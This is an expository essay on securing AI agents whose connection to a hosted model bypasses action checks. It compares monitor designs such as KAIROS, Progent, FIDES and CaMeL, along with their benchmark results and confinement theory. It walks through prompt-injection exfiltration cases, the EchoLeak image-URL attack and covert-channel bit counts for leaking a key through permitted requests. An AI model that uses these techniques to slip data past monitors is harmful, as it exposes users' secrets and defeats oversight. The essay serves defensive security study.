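# Checking an AI Agent's Actions While Its Connection to the Model Stays Open

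## How an agent uses its model, and where a gate can stand

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act over many steps. It can read files, run commands and send messages, using each result to choose the next step. The model usually runs on the servers of the company that offers it, the model provider, because the companies with the strongest models do not release copies. The software around the model, called the harness, often runs on the user's own machine. It sends text to the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and returns the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for programming.

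Agents make mistakes and outsiders can trick them, so careful users run them in a sandbox, which limits the files a program can touch and the outside addresses it can contact. A good sandbox can check every file write and network request that the agent's tools make. But everything the agent reads still goes to another company's servers, because the model must receive text to work on it, and every instruction the agent follows comes back from those servers. Anthropic warns in its guide to isolating Claude Code that the program sends prompts and files to the provider with or without a sandbox. Action-only mediation means checking an agent's effects on files, networks and people but not its exchange with the model.

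### One turn of a coding agent

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug that makes a web service reject valid logins. The repository holds the program, its tests and a configuration file. The configuration file contains the 256-bit secret key that the service uses to sign its login cookies, written as 64 hexadecimal characters. No attacker is involved. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex handles a request like this, and other harnesses work in much the same way.

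1. The harness builds a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the sandbox, the working directory and the developer's request. It sends all this to the provider over the internet. One such request, together with the model's reply, is an inference call.
2. The model replies from the provider's servers with some reasoning and a tool call, a structured request for the harness to do something. Here it asks for a shell command that prints the configuration file.
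3. The harness runs the command inside the sandbox. The file's contents pass from the disk to the command, and from the command to the harness. The key is still on the developer's machine.
4. The harness adds the output to the conversation and makes another inference call. The key travels to the provider.
5. The model asks for an edit to the login code and then for a run of the tests, with an inference call after each, until it sends a closing message instead of a tool call.

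A gate on file access and on the tools' network traffic would have recorded a permitted read, a permitted edit and a test run. The key still reached another company in the ordinary course of the work.

The key may reach the provider's server many times. A single bug fix takes dozens of requests to the model, according to *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026). In the version of Codex that Bolin described in January 2026, each request resent the whole conversation, partly so that OpenAI could serve customers who had opted out of data retention. By April, most Codex traffic had moved to a persistent connection, over which the harness sends only what is new while the provider's server keeps the earlier conversation in memory. The harness then sends the key once, and the key stays in that memory for as long as the connection lasts. Anyone inspecting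 this traffic would have to follow the whole connection, because a single message no longer contains its own context.

The harness also can't read some of the traffic it carries, so even a complete log of the exchange would be partly unreadable. Codex receives the model's reasoning as a short summary plus an encrypted block, which it stores and sends back on the next call for OpenAI's servers to decrypt. When a conversation grows too long, the provider can return a compressed version, which Bolin notes also includes an encrypted item.

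The replies that come back from the model control what the agent does. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains to developers that the model only produces structured requests, which other software carries out. This makes a gate on actions attractive, because there is always a program between the model's request and its effect. It also means that anyone who can alter the replies can choose what the agent attempts next.

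But an attacker can steer the agent without touching the connection. In prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them. A file in the example repository might contain an instruction to post the configuration file to a stranger's address. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to the model's input, where the user's instructions and untrusted content arrive in one stream and the model does not reliably tell them apart.

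Training has made such attacks harder. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports a success rate of roughly 0.1% for single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 on one benchmark, and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. Training helped much less when the instruction came from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that contained, among routine set-up steps, an instruction to encode the employee's cloud credentials and post them to an outside address. Claude followed the instruction in 24 of 25 runs. Human approval is also a weak safeguard, as Anthropic found that users accepted about 93% of permission prompts. These results are a reason to want a gate that depends on neither the model's judgement nor the user's approval.

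### The reference monitor

Computer security had a standard for such gates long before agents existed. Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and had to assume that some user would write hostile programs. The study proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorised uses. It required that the monitor be tamper-proof, that the system always invoke it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely.

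Anderson required that the system always invoke the monitor. If a system suspends the check for some programs, those programs "must be considered part of the security apparatus", so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. Anderson's example was a Honeywell computer whose hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory but switched that check off for most of the operating system. The operating system therefore counted as security apparatus, but at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to verify.

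Unchecked inference calls put the model provider in a similar position, at least for secrecy, because its servers receive whatever the agent reads and customers cannot verify those servers. The comparison holds only partly, since the actions the model requests still pass through the gate. Even so, a designer who exempts the connection from checks has to treat the provider as trusted, as Hempel and colleagues explicitly do.

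Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) gave the requirement to check everything its lasting name, complete mediation, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The opening part of the paper, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, defines it as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They meant this to cover start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running.

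Claude Code fell short at the first of these. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had consented. In the most direct case, the harness loaded a repository's settings file at start-up, and a command planted there ran before the prompt "Do you trust this folder?" appeared.

Most sandboxes' network rules are based on another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, that a system should refuse access by default and list the exceptions, because a forgotten exception then causes a visible failure rather than a silent leak. An egress allowlist, the list of outside addresses that an enclosed program may contact, applies this principle to the network.

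### Three places for a gate

Suppose the agent in the example follows a planted instruction. It writes a short script that reads the configuration file and posts the key to an outside address, then runs the script with a single command. Where a gate stands determines what it can do about this.

The closest a gate can be to the model is at tool dispatch, the point in the harness where a tool call becomes an action. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) puts a gate there. An application supplies rules for a task, and a checker whose core functions have machine-checked proofs examines each call before the tool runs. A gate at this point can check meaningful units, such as a message's body and recipient. Agenra can enforce a rule such as "send the public part of this report to Alice's directory address, at most once", because the call includes both and the checker has tracked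 where each came from.

That advantage disappears with the script. The gate receives a request to write a text file and a request to run a command, but the command's own actions don't pass through the gate. A reviewer could inspect the script's text beforehand, but it is easy to disguise what a program does. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues assume that tools perform only the effects they declare, and they state that their boundary does not isolate arbitrary Python code. Their assumption is fair for a mail tool but not for a shell, which can do almost anything.

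One level down, the operating system can restrict a running process. Claude Code uses the facilities that macOS and Linux provide for this. A command may read files, but it may write only inside the workspace, and by default it has no network access. Anthropic found that these restrictions cut permission prompts by 84%. Anthropic specifies that they also apply to a command's child processes, so the script's attempt to post the key fails.

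The wrapper doesn't cover all of the agent's tools. Anthropic cautions that in this mode Claude Code's built-in file tools run directly on the user's machine, as do its MCP servers, which are add-on programs that offer the agent more tools. Codex's sandbox likewise covers only its own shell tool. The wrapper can also be bypassed, because a privileged process outside it decides whether to apply it to each command, and a persuasive injected prompt or a click from a tired user can get that process to run something unrestricted. A user can enclose the whole harness instead, but must then put the provider's address on the allowlist or the agent stops working.

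The outermost of these places is the boundary of a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating-system kernel. The gate stands on the host, and only file operations and network requests reach it. These look the same whether they come from a tool call or a script, which is why Hempel and colleagues put their monitor there. The gate can refuse the script's request because the address is unknown. Administrator rights inside the machine do not let the agent bypass controls that the host enforces.

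The gate can inspect a file path or a destination, and some bytes, but not their meaning. If the script scrambles the key before sending it to a permitted address, a monitor at the wall cannot trace the bytes back to the configuration file, a limit Hempel and colleagues concede in their own design. The wall also keeps other security tools from monitoring what happens inside. When corporate security teams asked Anthropic why their monitoring software could not look inside the virtual machine of Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work, they were told that the isolation containing Claude also kept that software out.

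A gate does not automatically check the inference call in any of the three positions. The call does not go through tool dispatch, because it is not a tool call. At the operating system or the virtual machine's boundary, the call is an encrypted connection to a permitted address if the harness runs inside the enclosure. If the harness runs outside, the connection starts there too.

### The harness inside or outside the sandbox

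Anthropic has tried both arrangements with Cowork. At first the harness ran inside the virtual machine along with everything else. Claude operated as an ordinary Linux user, and the credentials stayed on the host. No process outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant an exception, which Anthropic counted as an advantage over Claude Code. But any failure while the virtual machine was starting made the whole product unusable. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop, the part of the harness that calls the model and passes on its requests, to the host and left code execution in the virtual machine. Claude could then still answer the user and help find the fault.

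Anthropic judges the security impact minimal because the virtual machine still controls the files and network access of any code the agent runs. That seems right for such code. But the move puts a program that acts on the model's replies back on the host, so safety now depends on how little those replies can make it do.

Moving the loop outside the sandbox also changes the path of the inference call. When the loop ran inside, its calls had to cross the sandbox's boundary, so the allowlist had to admit Anthropic's address for every program in the sandbox. With the loop outside, the calls start on the host. Anthropic says that in the version of Claude Desktop for companies that bring their own model provider, the agent engine sends the inference requests and the sandboxed shell makes its connections separately. Anthropic exempts the app's inference traffic from the allowlist, so the shell no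 longer needs access to the provider. Code in the sandbox has one fewer way out, but the agent's conversation with the model no longer passes through the gate at the boundary.

Anthropic also separated the harness from the sandbox in its hosted agent service, at first for reliability, but the change fixed a security flaw too. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the service once kept the harness, the session log and the sandbox in a single container. If the container failed, the session was lost, and connecting the agent to a customer's private network was awkward. Code written by Claude also ran alongside the system's credentials, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment. An attacker who stole the credentials could start new, unrestricted sessions. The engineers moved the harness out of the container, made the container a tool that the harness calls, and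 put the credentials out of reach of the generated code.

In a later option, the agent loop runs on Anthropic's infrastructure and the tools run on the customer's, as VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials* reported. The loop makes inference calls from Anthropic's side, so none leave the customer's network. The signing key in the example would still leave, in the result of a tool call.

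### Three meanings of "the model connection"

People use the phrase "the model connection" for three different kinds of traffic, and a rule that governs one might not apply to the others.

The agent cannot work without its inference calls, which send the conversation to the provider and return the model's reasoning and tool calls.

The same internet address usually offers other functions, such as file storage. An allowlist that allows the address allows all of them, for anyone with an account. Anthropic cautions administrators that the agent's shell can reach a shared host with any account's credentials, including an account outside the organisation. An attacker used this access to get files out of Cowork through Anthropic's own upload function, and Anthropic has since described an allowlist entry as a "capability grant".

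The provider runs some tools itself, most commonly web search. The model requests a search, the provider's servers run it and return the results to the model, and this can happen several times within one request from the harness. Anthropic tells developers that the search has usually finished by the time the harness is notified, so the harness receives a record of the search but cannot refuse it. The customer's allowlist does not apply, because the outside traffic starts at the provider. If the agent in the example looked up an error message after reading the configuration file, the model would write the query with the key in its context, and the developer's sandbox would record only another inference call.

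The agent will still fix the bug if an operator switches off provider-side search, routes searches through their own server, or uses a proxy to refuse uploads to strangers' accounts, but it cannot continue without inference calls.

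## Designs that check every action and trust the model provider

A design uses action-only mediation if every effect the agent can have on files, networks or people must pass a monitor that can refuse it, while inference calls go to the provider whatever they contain. A system that logs its inference calls still qualifies, because logging doesn't block them.

KAIROS is the clearest example, because Hempel and colleagues write the exception into their threat model and state which guarantees depend on it. They separate confinement from authorization. Confinement means that an effect leaves the agent's enclosure only through the monitor, and only after the monitor releases it. Authorization means choosing which effects to release. Under stated assumptions, they guarantee confinement even if the agent is wholly hostile, but they measure authorization rather than guarantee it.

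### How KAIROS holds back an action

KAIROS runs an unmodified agent inside a microVM, a lightweight virtual machine. Three channels connect the machine to the host. The file channel carries the working directory. The host keeps the user's files read-only and collects the agent's changes in a layer on top, so the agent sees its edits without altering the originals. The network channel is a proxy on the host, and a firewall rule forces all outbound traffic through it. The proxy can decrypt this traffic because programs inside the machine accept its certificates. The control channel is the agent's terminal, which carries the user's task in and the answer out. KAIROS treats the rest of the machine's disk, including the agent's tools and credentials, as part of the agent, and the monitor ignores it.

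The monitor receives everything that crosses the three channels as an event with a channel, direction, operation, target and content. It can release each outgoing effect, refuse it permanently, or defer it until more evidence arrives.

Hempel and colleagues added the option to defer because an attack and legitimate work often begin in the same way. In their example, an agent setting up a repository follows an outsider's guide, which includes installing a pre-commit hook, a script that runs before each commit. Many legitimate projects use such hooks, so refusing the write would break ordinary work, but releasing it might put malicious code in the user's files. KAIROS defers the write, and the agent continues with the hook in place in its own view of the files. When the agent makes a commit, the hook tries to send the user's private key to a stranger. The monitor refuses that request, and the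 attempt is good reason to discard the hook too.

The monitor handles each kind of effect differently. It stages file writes and deletions in the separate layer, where it can later apply or discard them. It delays requests that would change something on another server and gives the agent a placeholder reply so that work can continue. It can't delay a request that fetches a page, because the agent needs the contents, so it must decide whether to allow the request before sending it. Once the monitor has deferred one effect, it holds later effects too and settles them all together.

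If the answer is no, the monitor discards the staged writes and tells the agent which effects it withheld. It cannot undo what the agent has already read. The conversation may still contain a placeholder reply for a request that never went out, and the monitor can't remove it without access to the agent's context, which an unmodified agent doesn't provide.

### Labels, and an oracle with limited power

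The operator writes a short policy file that names the trusted sources, the sensitive data and the destinations allowed to receive it. The monitor uses this file to give incoming content an integrity label, which records whether it came from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label, which places it on a scale from public to critical. When values combine, the result takes the more restrictive label, so trusted text mixed with untrusted text becomes untrusted, and public data mixed with sensitive data becomes sensitive.

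Labels are hard to follow through a language model, because nobody can say exactly which input words shaped which output words. KAIROS therefore labels content as it enters and looks for matching text as it leaves. The monitor keeps one set of values that the agent received from trusted sources and another of the tokens it received from sensitive ones. It then checks each outgoing effect in order:

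1. If a rule forbids the effect, the monitor refuses it.
2. The values that steer the effect, such as a recipient, a web address or a command, must each equal a value in the trusted set, ignoring capitals and spaces. The body of a message doesn't have to match, because a summary of an email will naturally contain the email's words.
3. If any sensitive token appears anywhere in the effect, the destination must have clearance for it.

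The monitor releases an effect that passes all of these checks and defers one that fails the second or third.

If the monitor fails to recognise a sensitive value, the data may leak, whereas missing a trusted value only delays a harmless action. Hempel and colleagues therefore assume, for authorization only, that the agent obeys injected instructions but does not disguise values on its own initiative. For an agent that does disguise them, they claim only confinement.

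A decision oracle approves or refuses the deferred effects. It can be a person or another policy engine, but in the evaluation it is a separate language model with no tools. It receives the user's task, the policy, the sequence of events so far and the deferred effects, each with a note of where its values came from. It can release only what the monitor has deferred and can never overturn a refusal. This limit matters because the oracle has to read untrusted material, which an attacker can use to try to influence its decisions. If the oracle's output is unreadable or the call fails, the monitor counts that as a refusal. A hosted oracle also adds a second model connection, from the trusted host, which carries the record of what the agent has been doing.

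Suppose the operator in the login example has marked the configuration file containing the signing key as sensitive. If a planted script posts the key to an unknown address, the request fails the second and third checks, and the monitor holds it. When there is no attacker, the harness still puts the same 64 characters into its next inference call, which passes through the same proxy. The proxy decrypts the call, logs it and releases it. It could run the same match on the decrypted text, but refusing the call would stop the agent as soon as it had read anything sensitive.

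### What the guarantees rest on

Hempel and colleagues state three guarantees, which hold however the agent behaves and however the monitor decides:

- Every effect that leaves the isolated environment passes the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

The guarantees hold only if the mediated channels are the only ways out of the enclosure, the host and the monitor are trustworthy and correct, and the model provider does not collude with the attacker. The connection to the provider is counted as an "internal channel".

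The exemption is practical, because people want agents that use frontier models, and those run on the provider's servers. Hempel and colleagues add that anyone who runs the model inside the enclosure can trivially drop the assumption that the provider is trustworthy. That is logically right, but the user is then limited to models that companies release for others to run.

Treating the connection to the model provider as internal puts the provider's servers inside the boundary too. Those servers have other connections that bypass the monitor, so the assumption that the mediated channels are the only ways out is false, and the design has to rely on the provider's good conduct.

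Data can leak through the provider even when the provider isn't colluding with anyone. A web search run by the provider can pass the key to a third party, and the attacker who got files out of Cowork used Anthropic's own upload function. KAIROS as described releases all traffic to the provider, so it would release an upload like that one.

The exemption also fits poorly with the rest of the threat model, which treats the agent and its model as possibly hostile in every action. A hostile model doesn't need an action to get data to the provider, because the harness sends the provider everything the agent reads. So the guarantees cover a misaligned or backdoored model that tries to delete files or contact strangers, as Hempel and colleagues say, but not if that model is working with someone who controls the provider's servers.

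The threat model also excludes escape from the virtual machine, attacks that only make the system unavailable, covert channels, and harm done by the agent's response text alone. A covert channel passes information through something not meant to carry it, such as the timing of permitted requests, and how much it can carry is a separate calculation. Because response text is excluded, KAIROS does not hold back what the agent tells its user. If the agent's closing message advises the developer to paste a command into an ordinary terminal outside the enclosure, the monitor delivers the message and cannot observe what the command does there.

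### What the benchmarks measured

Hempel and colleagues tested KAIROS on three benchmarks for prompt injection. AgentDojo simulates banking, travel, Slack and office software, with 97 user tasks and 629 injection cases, in which something the agent reads contains an attacker's instruction. AgentDyn has 560 injection cases and 60 open-ended tasks, in which the agent finds out what to do as it goes. In AutoDojo, which reuses three of AgentDojo's four settings, the attacker's language model rewrites each injection over six rounds to get past the defence.

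| Benchmark | Agent model | Successful attacks, undefended | Successful attacks, KAIROS | Tasks completed without attack, undefended | Tasks completed without attack, KAIROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

The undefended figures for AgentDyn and AutoDojo come from those benchmarks' own publications. Each configuration ran only once, so the small gain in completed tasks on AgentDojo is probably noise, but the fall in successful attacks is far too large to be noise. The share of successful attacks on AgentDojo also fell with two open-weight agents, from 28.3% to 1.3% with Qwen3.6-35B and from 32.3% to 2.4% with Llama-3.3-70B.

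Holding actions back lowers task completion when the work is open-ended. Under attack on AgentDyn, the agent completed 37.1% of the user's tasks with KAIROS and 55.5% without it. Tasks that had to continue past one held effect succeeded at 90% of their usual rate, and those that had to continue past two or more at 62%, because later steps often need the result of an earlier one.

To find out what the oracle contributes, Hempel and colleagues also ran a strict version on AgentDojo that refuses every action the policy would otherwise defer. It stopped about as many attacks as the full system but completed only 42.7% of the tasks when there was no attack. This suggests that the policy provides the security, while deferral and the oracle together let the agent complete more tasks. The oracle looks less safe against the adaptive attacker. The attacks that still succeeded on AutoDojo targeted tasks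 in which the user tells the agent to do what a document says, and the oracle treated the attacker's text as what the user wanted. This attacker could see only whether each attempt had worked, so the 8.8% is a lower bound for a better-informed attacker.

The overhead is small. Mediation adds about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each network request, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to reply. The oracle's calls increase token use by 17.7% in ordinary runs and 33.6% under attack.

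These scores measure authorization and provide very little evidence about confinement. The benchmarks simulate their tools as objects in memory, so there was no virtual machine boundary for an attack to cross. Hempel and colleagues added an adapter that turned each simulated tool call into an event for the monitor. These events named the tool and its arguments, which a real boundary does not reveal, so the tested policy had more information than a deployed one would. Hempel and colleagues also point out that no existing benchmark builds an attack from individually legitimate steps.

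The tests also did not cover the open connection. Every attack was an injection that counted as a success only if the agent performed some action. None involved a provider that misused the data it received, or someone who altered the model's replies in transit. Even if every attack had failed, an operator would learn nothing about what happens to data at the provider.

### How other designs treat the model endpoint

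Monitors that check tool calls at dispatch usually do not cover the inference call. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against rules about the tool's name and arguments. A language model drafts the rules from the user's task and revises them as the agent learns more. A solver for logical formulas then checks whether a revision would permit any call that the old rules did not. A revision that would do so needs approval, and any other takes effect at once. Shi, He and colleagues call this "monotonic confinement", meaning that the set of permitted calls cannot grow without approval. The term describes a limit on the agent's authority and does not imply that information is contained.

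Shi and colleagues check tool calls because "all external effects of an agent occur through them". Their formal description treats the agent as a function that takes the latest observation and returns the next action, and the rules apply to that action. Passing the observation to the function isn't an event in this description, so no rule can check it, even though this step sends the data to another company when the model is hosted. They also exclude attacks on the agent's text output from their scope.

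Shi and colleagues used Progent to cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with GPT-4o as the agent. Hempel and colleagues ran Progent in their own harness with GPT-4.1, and 11.5% of attacks succeeded. Neither figure covers attacks by the model provider.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) also places a trusted controller between the model's proposals and the tools, and assumes that the attacker cannot modify the model. The controller checks whether a payment's recipient came from the bill that the user named, so it can catch an attack that changes only the recipient and leaves the tool and the amount the same. With Qwen3-max as the agent, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 21.2% to zero. The assumption about the model matters because a user of a hosted model cannot check that the provider is serving the model it names.

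*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) presents a reference architecture for Kubernetes, the widely used system for running programs across many machines. The architecture does include the agent's connection to the model, and lists it as a risk. It starts from the principle that the model is not a security boundary and assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent. All of the agent's actions must go through a gateway or the cluster's own control interface, and the principle ends, "There is no unmediated path." But the network rules that follow allow the agent to reach one model endpoint, as well as the gateway and the cluster's name service. Narasimha makes it optional to route model traffic through the gateway too.

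Narasimha places the model provider outside the cluster's trust boundary, while Hempel and colleagues place it inside theirs. Sensitive text in the conversation reaches the provider in both designs, but Narasimha lists "Exfiltration through the model channel" among the remaining risks and tries to reduce what there is to leak. Tool servers do not share their credentials, and log tools remove keys and personal data before they return a result. In the login example, a file tool that blanked out the signing key would protect it without any check on the connection, because the agent can fix the bug without knowing the key. The agent does need the source code, so that would still reach the provider. Narasimha's architecture is a design study with no measurements.

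Information-flow designs come closer to controlling the connection, because they label the conversation itself. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches integrity and confidentiality labels to every message. They assume that adversaries cannot observe queries to the model and class these queries as "inconsequential", so FIDES checks its policy only before tool calls. They note that where this is inappropriate, the check can move to an earlier line of the program so that it also covers queries.

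With that change, a single confidential file could stop a simple agent. The conversation takes on the label of everything in it, so the next query after the agent reads the file would be labeled confidential, and a policy that did not clear the provider for confidential data would block it. FIDES has a partial solution, which Costa and colleagues built for another purpose. When a tool returns something more sensitive than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can then use a mail tool to send the variable's contents without receiving them itself, and the conversation's label does not rise. If the model needs information about the contents, it can query an isolated second model. FIDES treats the second model as a tool, so the existing policy check already applies to what that model receives.

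FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo when it had suitable policies. But it guarantees only that data does not flow directly to the wrong place. An observer can still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order, and the guarantee does not cover timing.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL makes a stricter separation, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and returns values such as an email address. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks it before any sensitive step. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found ways to leak a secret past this tracking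 and built a harness with machine-checked proofs in response.

As a side benefit, CaMeL can hide tool results from the privileged model's provider. Reading out an address is easier than planning, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own machine. Willison concludes that a cloud model could direct the work while private data stays on the user's device. If the quarantined model is hosted too, the data goes to that model's provider.

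This works best for what Costa and colleagues call data-independent tasks, such as forwarding three emails, where the same sequence of tool calls is right whatever the data contain. Fixing the login bug is not data-independent, because the right edit depends on code that the planner never sees. The quarantined model would have to do most of the programming, and the user would lose the advantage of the stronger model. Tests by Hempel and colleagues suggest a similar limitation even in office work. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL let only 0.2% of attacks through on AgentDojo but completed 38.0% of the tasks when there was no attack. The researchers left CaMeL out of the AgentDyn tests because it fixes its program before the task begins.

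Of these designs, the Host Governance Contract (*HGC*; Majid, 2026) specifies the broadest control. It is meant to let organisations change their agent supplier without losing control of what the agent may do. The supplier's software proposes actions, and a host under the organisation's control decides whether to allow them and keeps the records. Unlike the other designs, HGC counts sending a confidential document to a cloud model as an action that needs the host's permission, even if the agent calls no tool. Permission to use a provider doesn't cover every disclosure to it, and switching to a new provider requires a fresh decision about protected data.

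By the first of those rules, HGC falls outside action-only mediation. But HGC is a specification without an implementation, and Majid does not say how a host would recognise a confidential passage among the dozens of inference calls in a single bug fix. The supplier must also declare any effects that the host can't mediate, and the claim of compatibility then excludes them. A supplier whose harness calls its own model directly could presumably avoid the rule by declaring inference calls to be such an effect.

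Majid also concedes that HGC cannot control what an approved provider does with data it was allowed to receive. The host can decide whether a provider may have the signing key, but only before the call goes out.

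## What confinement means, and how much a permitted action can leak

Once an agent has read a secret, a gate can only limit what the agent does next. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how far such limits can protect the secret. He imagined a customer who gives private data to a service, a program that someone else owns. Wrong results would give the customer evidence for a complaint, but the customer will usually see no sign if the service passes the data to its owner. Lampson called preventing that leak the confinement problem.

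An agent with a hosted model fits this description well. The user is the customer, the model does the work, and the provider owns the model.

### Lampson's three kinds of channel

Lampson listed the ways a service could leak and sorted them into three groups:

- **Storage channels** are places where the service can write and an outsider can later read, such as a temporary file. A coding agent has many of these, including shared folders and comments in a public repository.
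- **Legitimate channels** carry information to the owner as part of the service's normal business. Lampson's example is the bill.
- **Covert channels** are not meant to carry information at all. A service can alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, for example, while another program on the same machine measures the slowdown. The signal is noisy, but a suitable code makes it reliable at some rate, however small the effect.

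Later writers use "covert channel" more broadly, so that it includes hidden messages in storage and in the choice of permitted actions.

Lampson also proposed rules for confinement. A confined program must not keep any data between calls, because it could store a customer's data for its owner to retrieve later. If a confined program calls another program, the customer must either trust that program or confine it too. This rule applies to inference calls, so a customer who can't run the model inside the enclosure has to trust the provider, as KAIROS does. Codex's persistent connection also breaks the rule about memory, because the provider's server keeps the earlier conversation.

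The bill is harder to deal with, because the owner must get a copy. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted form of bill could still carry "a few bits or tens of bits". AI companies commonly charge by the token, a word fragment that the model reads or writes, so the modern equivalent is the token count. Suppose a bank ran a vendor's model on its own sealed machines and paid by usage. The conversations would stay inside, but the vendor would receive the token count every month. A single total between zero and a billion tokens carries at most about 30 bits. If the invoice instead lists each reply separately, and the model can pad each reply to any of 1,024 lengths, each line carries 10 bits, and 26 lines are enough to leak the login service's 256-bit signing key.

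Lampson's remedy was to let the customer determine everything that enters the channel. Here, a flat monthly fee would achieve that. A provider that hosts the model already has the conversation, so it learns little more from the bill. A reseller, or anyone else who sees the charges but not the conversation, could still learn something from the invoice.

### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced noninterference, the standard formal definition of a system that doesn't leak. According to SRI, the research institute where the theory was developed, one part of a system does not interfere with another if none of the first part's actions can influence what is later visible to the second.

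For secrets, it is convenient to compare two runs of the same system. Let *s* be the secret, *p* the public inputs, including anything an attacker sends, and view(*s*, *p*) everything an outside observer sees. Noninterference requires that

view(*s*, *p*) = view(*s*′, *p*) for all *s*, *s*′ and *p*.

If only the secret changes, the observer must see no difference.

A gate cannot guarantee noninterference if it leaves the agent any choice that an observer can see. Suppose the gate lets the login agent fetch either of two documentation pages, and someone at the documentation site can see which one it fetched. After reading the signing key, the agent fetches the first page if the key begins with a 0 and the second if it begins with a 1. Both requests are allowed, but the observer can learn the first bit of the key. Inspecting the requests more closely doesn't help, because the gate has only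 one run to inspect, and noninterference also depends on what the agent would have done with a different key. To prevent the leak, the gate could fetch both pages on a fixed schedule regardless of what the agent requests, or the operator could keep the key away from the agent. Allowing only one page isn't enough, since the agent can still choose whether to fetch it.

Useful agents also have to violate noninterference on purpose. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's availability. The answers depend on private data, so giving them violates noninterference.

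### Counting the bits

If some leakage is unavoidable, the next best thing is to limit it. Lampson suggested this as a less demanding alternative for customers who could accept a small leak.

Suppose the agent takes *n* permitted actions and chooses each from *k* options. The policy treats the options alike, but an observer can tell them apart. There are *k*ⁿ possible sequences, so the observer learns at most

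log₂(*k*ⁿ) = *n* log₂ *k* bits.

The count of options, *k*, has to include everything the observer can distinguish. If each request can also arrive in any of eight recognisable time slots, *k* is eight times larger and each request carries three more bits. Being able to stop early adds less than one bit to the total across all requests.

If an agent is permitted to fetch any of the 1,024 pages on a documentation site, each fetch can carry 10 bits. The table shows how many fetches the agent would need to leak secrets of different sizes, and how long they would take under a limit of 1,000 requests a day.

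| Secret | Size in bits | Requests needed | Time at 1,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing key | 256 | 26 | 37 minutes |
| Customer record of one kilobyte | 8,000 | 800 | 19 hours |
| Source code of ten megabytes | 80 million | 8 million | 22 years |
| Model weights of one terabyte | 8 trillion | 800 billion | 2.2 million years |

Compression would shorten some of these times, but rate limits would still protect large assets far better than small secrets. Cutting the limit to 10 requests a day would make most agents useless, and the key would still leak in under three days.

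The key is somewhat less safe than the table suggests, because an attacker doesn't need every bit to leak. Twenty requests reveal 200 bits. An attacker who has a login cookie signed with the key can then test guesses for the other 56 bits offline, which is feasible with enough hardware. Some secrets are only one bit, such as whether a company has accepted a takeover offer.

Restricting the options is also a weak defence, because the leak grows only with the logarithm of *k*. Reducing the site from 1,024 pages to 32 only halves the leak. The leak is directly proportional to the number of actions, and that number has to include every session in which the agent has seen the secret, because a fresh allowance for each new session would give the agent more requests.

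These numbers also assume that the agent chooses from a short list of options. If it can write 64 characters of its own into a web address, one request carries the whole key. Free prose has room for even more, hidden through steganography. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) analyses EchoLeak, a real attack that used a web address in this way. An email instructed Microsoft 365 Copilot to put the user's data into the address of an image in its answer, and the user's software then fetched the image. Copilot's answers contain images anyway, so a gate that checked only whether the agent may include images would have let the attack through.

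### The rates that the US government accepted

The US Defense Department had to decide how much covert leakage it could tolerate in computers that held classified data. Its evaluation criteria for secure systems first appeared in 1983 and became a department standard in 1985. According to *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), the criteria required covert channel analysis for classes B2 through A1, the highest.

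The criteria include *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, which sets out three rates:

- Above 100 bits per second, a channel counts as "high" bandwidth. Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak as fast as an ordinary device could print.
- Below 1 bit per second, a channel is acceptable in most settings. Many slow channels were built deep into a system's design and would have been very expensive to remove.
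- Above 1 bit in ten seconds, the system should be able to audit use of the channel wherever possible, so that administrators can detect a serious leak and respond.

The guideline treats the choice as a trade-off, because the techniques that slow a covert channel often slow legitimate users as well.

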